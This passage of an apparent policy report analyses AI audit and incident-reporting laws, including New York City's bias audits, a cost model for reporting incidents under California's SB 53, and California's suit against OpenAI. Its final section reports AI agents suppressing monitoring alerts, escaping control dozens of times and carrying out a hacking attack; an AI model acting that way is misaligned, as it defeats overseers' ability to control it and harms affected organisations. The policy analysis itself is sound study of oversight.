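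Anthropic has proposed stronger terms for evaluators than any of the American laws contain. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the policy framework Anthropic published in June 2026 would have evaluators review a developer's unredacted risk report and publish any disagreements with it. The framework also suggests government funding as an alternative to a shared pool.

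### New York City's experiment with compulsory AI audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants to have an independent auditor test the tool for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also post a summary of the results. The auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

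The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but not to act on it.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 student investigators to look for the audits on employers' websites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. An employer largely decides for itself whether its tool falls within the law's definition, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is hiding one, never ordered one or doesn't need one. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply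 to them.

The city's enforcement was also weak. New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff misdirected 75% of them.

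An employer can be fined at most $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, although each day can count as a separate violation. Some employers with poor impact ratios may prefer to risk these fines rather than publish results that rejected applicants could use as evidence in a discrimination lawsuit.

Frontier developers would find it harder to avoid an audit this way. There are only a few of them, and Illinois defines who must be audited mainly by revenue, which a company can't easily reinterpret. But the Comptroller's second review matters for any audit law, because a regulator that never repeats its own checks can believe for years that almost everyone complies.

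### Is it worth reporting an incident?

In the reporting condition from the earlier section, SB 53 sets the full penalty, F, at no more than $1 million. A developer that reports an incident on time owes nothing for the report itself, because SB 53 penalises hiding an incident and not having one. But once the incident comes to light, the developer may face other costs, x, such as lawsuits. If these are the same however it comes to light, reporting pays only when

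x ≤ pF / (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the incident comes out anyway.

| Chance that the incident comes out anyway | Largest other cost at which reporting still pays |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | About $10,000 |
| 20% | $250,000 |
| 50% | $1 million |
| 90% | $9 million |

A serious lawsuit can easily cost more than $250,000 in legal fees alone. So when only a developer's staff know about an incident, the penalty by itself gives the developer little reason to report it.

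Leniency does little to change this. Suppose the incident also reveals that the developer broke its own framework, which could cost another $1 million in penalties, and that lawsuits would cost $5 million. Even if the state waived all $2 million in penalties, reporting would still cost $5 million, because the state has no power to waive the cost of lawsuits. At a 20% chance of exposure, staying silent would have an expected cost of 20% of $7 million, or $1.4 million.

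Larger penalties could make a discount worth having. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the Commission imposed that full fine for silence and none after disclosure, then at a 20% chance of exposure, reporting would pay even if it brought up to €150 million in other costs.

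Concealing an incident may also raise the other costs. If a jury tripled the damages because a developer had hidden an incident, the level of other costs below which reporting is cheaper would rise from $250,000 to $500,000 at a 20% chance of exposure. Above a one-in-three chance, reporting would always be cheaper. Protecting whistleblowers, as SB 53 does, raises the chance of exposure without requiring the state to give up any penalty. Many developers will also report simply because the law requires it, just as most of Connecticut's polluters appeared to comply despite tiny expected fines.

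### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. No court has ruled on these allegations.

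Bonta brought the case under older and broader laws than SB 53. He claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance and that its safety promises were deceptive, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

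The total depends on what counts as a violation. Bonta's office alleges at least 80 cyber incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If each were one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000. If a court instead counted each of a million users who had relied on a misleading promise, they would come to $2.5 billion. Even a generous discount under SB 53 would not have reduced these penalties.

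OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed out that since the attack the company had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. He also said OpenAI had cooperated with Bonta's office and would continue to.

The state has used some of OpenAI's own disclosures against it. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's admission in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a research report a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta's office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

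However, the complaint also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with federal websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered mainly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI told CBS that it looked forward to providing information.

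The other incidents are a better test than the attack of whether voluntary disclosure backfires, because outsiders might never have discovered some of them. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret. Other developers will have less reason to search their own logs if the state wins large penalties for incidents that OpenAI found and disclosed itself, but more reason to be candid if the court penalises OpenAI mainly for false assurances or for withholding evidence. Bonta could encourage candour before a verdict by explaining what credit, if any, his office gives for early and complete disclosure.
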